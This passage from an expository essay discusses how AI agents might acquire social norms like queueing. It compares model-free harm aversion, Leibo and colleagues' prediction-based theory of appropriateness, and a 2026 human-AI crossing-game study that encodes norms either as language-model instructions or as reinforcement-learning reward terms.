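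There is less evidence that the aversion comes from model-free learning. *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* reports that people who more strongly rejected harming one person to help several also tended to rely more on model-free learning when their choices could hurt someone else. The correlation was 0.37 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.62) in an exploratory analysis of 36 people.

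The account also has trouble with some of the dilemmas it was meant to explain. Suppose the man stands on a trapdoor over the track, and a switch would drop him in front of the trolley. *Models of morality* notes that people accept dropping him much more readily than pushing him, as a stored aversion to pushing would predict. But people also judge harm more severely when it is the means of saving others than when it is a side effect. In the trapdoor case the man's body stops the trolley, while in the side-track case the person's death does not help save anyone. Both cases require only flipping a switch, so a learner has to know what causes what to tell them apart. *Models of morality* concludes that such judgements probably come from interactions between the two systems.

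Stored aversion can also fail to prevent harmful acts that don't look harmful. Cushman and colleagues give the example of signing an order for torture, which feels nothing like hurting someone. Similarly, a delivery robot that had learned not to push past people might still reserve every place at the counter electronically. Large enough rewards for pushing in would also eventually overcome the aversion, because a model-free value is an estimate of future reward and would rise with them.

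### Predicting what a person in one's position would do

In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues described a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a lost phone. A designer can easily write a reward for a clean room, but not one that includes all the common sense people expect. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, point out that a language model has already learned that people want their phones back, so a designer can tell it to behave as a human janitor would.

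They think people work in a similar way. In their theory, a person decides how to act by asking, in effect, "what does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" The brain contains something like a language model, trained on the surrounding culture. It takes in the situation, adds relevant memories and predicts what the person would do next, without adding up rewards. The person then does it. For example, if Alice is hungry, likes apples and sees an apple and a banana, the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she is likely to eat the banana instead.

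*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a sanction as information from other people that reverses which of two actions is more likely. Suppose a newcomer has a 60% chance of walking straight to the counter and a 40% chance of joining the queue. The newcomer then hears someone tell another customer "there is a queue, you know", and the chance of joining the queue rises to 90%, leaving a 10% chance of walking to the counter. The remark changed what the newcomer expects a customer to do without penalizing the newcomer.

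The formal definition seems too broad, because telling the newcomer that the counter is closed could reverse their choice without expressing disapproval. It also seems too narrow, because it excludes a disapproving frown that only lowers the chance of pushing in from 60% to 55%. The theory's informal definition, an expression of approval or disapproval, works better in both cases.

A behaviour is a norm, on this account, if strangers across a community customarily approve of it or disapprove of the alternative. The theory aims to explain five facts about norms:

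| Fact | Example | Explanation in the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Norms depend on context | Loud talk is fine outdoors but rude in a cinema | The prediction depends on the situation and the person's role |
| Their content is often arbitrary | People greet each other with a handshake | Precedent can establish almost any pattern |
| People mostly follow them automatically | People lower their voices indoors without thinking | A familiar situation needs only a short prediction |
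| They can change quickly | In one experiment, a minority of about 25% converted the whole group to its convention | Each person who changes adds a precedent for the others |
| Sanctions maintain them | People gossip about those who break a norm | Sanctions change the predictions of everyone who learns of them |

The last explanation is partly a matter of definition, since the theory counts a behaviour as a norm only if sanctions support it.

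Leibo and colleagues also distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to someone. A person recalls an explicit norm when it is relevant, whereas practice builds an implicit norm into the network. Leibo and colleagues think people usually follow the implicit norm when the two conflict, and compare this with language models, where training changes behaviour more reliably than instructions do. A delivery robot with years of practice at queueing might therefore queue even after someone has told it to go to the front.

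### Whether prediction explains more than reward

Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect people and that reward models can explain many of the same facts. In such a model, driving on the left and driving on the right can both be stable because nobody gains by changing sides alone, which explains why a norm can be arbitrary. Sanctions keep the norm in place by reducing the reward for violating it.

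Their main argument for prediction is that it is simpler. A reward model needs a process that maximises reward, and the researcher has to supply a list of what each person finds rewarding. Their theory needs only prediction. It treats the careful weighing of costs and benefits as a practice people learn, for example from economics courses, and it treats preferences as something that experience keeps changing.

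This comparison leaves out what the predictor has to learn beforehand. A network trained on a huge record of human behaviour will reproduce the five facts because they are in the record. That is useful for simulating people, but it doesn't explain how the patterns arose. The researchers say their approach is less useful for studying the origins of culture. They also argue that standard reinforcement learning has trouble learning from sanctions on others. Vinitsky and colleagues built agents that could do this by adding a classifier to an ordinary reward learner, so the difficulty applies only to the simplest reward learners.

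Prediction has a clear advantage for the delivery robot because the designer need not list the details of queueing. But it doesn't ensure good behaviour, since people sometimes push in when nobody is looking, and an accurate predictor would learn that too. The robot also has to know its role, because a courier, a customer and a machine may have different places in the queue, and there are few precedents for machines. If the local custom is unusual, the robot first has to discover it, which language models often failed to do in NormGym.

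### The same norms as instructions and as reward

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) compares two of these approaches on the same task. In the study, 96 people played a game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same crossing. Each player starts with 50 points, loses some by changing speed and gains 50 by crossing first. A collision leaves the vehicle with −100 points and the pedestrian with −150.

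The researchers compared good and bad outcomes in 3,456 games and identified three principles. The first is that players should make the outcome clear early. A neural network estimated the probability that the pedestrian would go first, that the vehicle would go first, or that they would collide, and the researchers measured the uncertainty as

*h* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

If the three probabilities are equal, *h* is about 1.58. If they are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, it is about 0.54.

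One player should also go ahead while the other gives way. The researchers described each player's behaviour by an angle from 0° (selfish) to 90° (altruistic). In good games the two angles added up to about 90°. A lower total meant that both players were racing, and a higher total meant that both were holding back. Finally, the player with an advantage, such as a shorter distance to the crossing, should usually go first.

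Yang and colleagues put these principles into instructions for a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model was too slow to play in real time, so they trained a small network to copy its decisions and tested the copy with 24 new people. The combined score of the person and the program was nearly four times as high as with basic instructions, and 43% higher than when two people played each other. It was only 12% higher than with instructions that prioritized avoiding collisions, so much of the improvement over the basic instructions may have come from caution.

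The researchers also trained two agents by reinforcement learning. One learned from a reward based on its own score and progress. The other received additional terms for the norms on each step:

0.010 × Δ*W*/100 − 0.010 × max(0, *E* − 5.27) − 0.020 × |*S* − 90|/90

Δ*W* is the change in the two players' expected combined score, *E* is the uncertainty accumulated so far, and *S* is the sum of their angles. For example, if both players race and *S* is 75°, the last term subtracts about 0.003 on that step.

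By the end of training, the estimated chance of a collision was about 5% for the agent with the norm terms and 15% for the agent without them. In a tournament of ten programs, the agent with the norm terms had the highest individual and combined scores, just ahead of the copy of the language model given the norms as instructions. The agent without the norm terms also scored fairly well, but its opponents did badly.

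Norms in the reward worked about as well as norms in the instructions, at least against other programs. The reinforcement learning agents never played people, and their tournament opponents were mostly the same kinds they had trained against. The comparison between the two agents is also harder to interpret because the researchers doubled the weight on collision risk for the agent with the norm terms, from 0.015 to 0.030, which could account for part of its safer behaviour. The published formula has no separate term for respecting the other player's advantage, although the combined score may encourage this indirectly.

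These principles differ from the queue norm in two ways. The researchers found them by comparing scores, without asking whether anyone approved or disapproved, so they may be closer to good ways to coordinate than to social norms. Following them also usually helps the player who follows them, because a collision is bad for both players, whereas a robot that waits its turn gives up time for other people's benefit. A harder test would steadily raise the reward for crossing first for both kinds of agent, and record the reward at which each stopped giving way.
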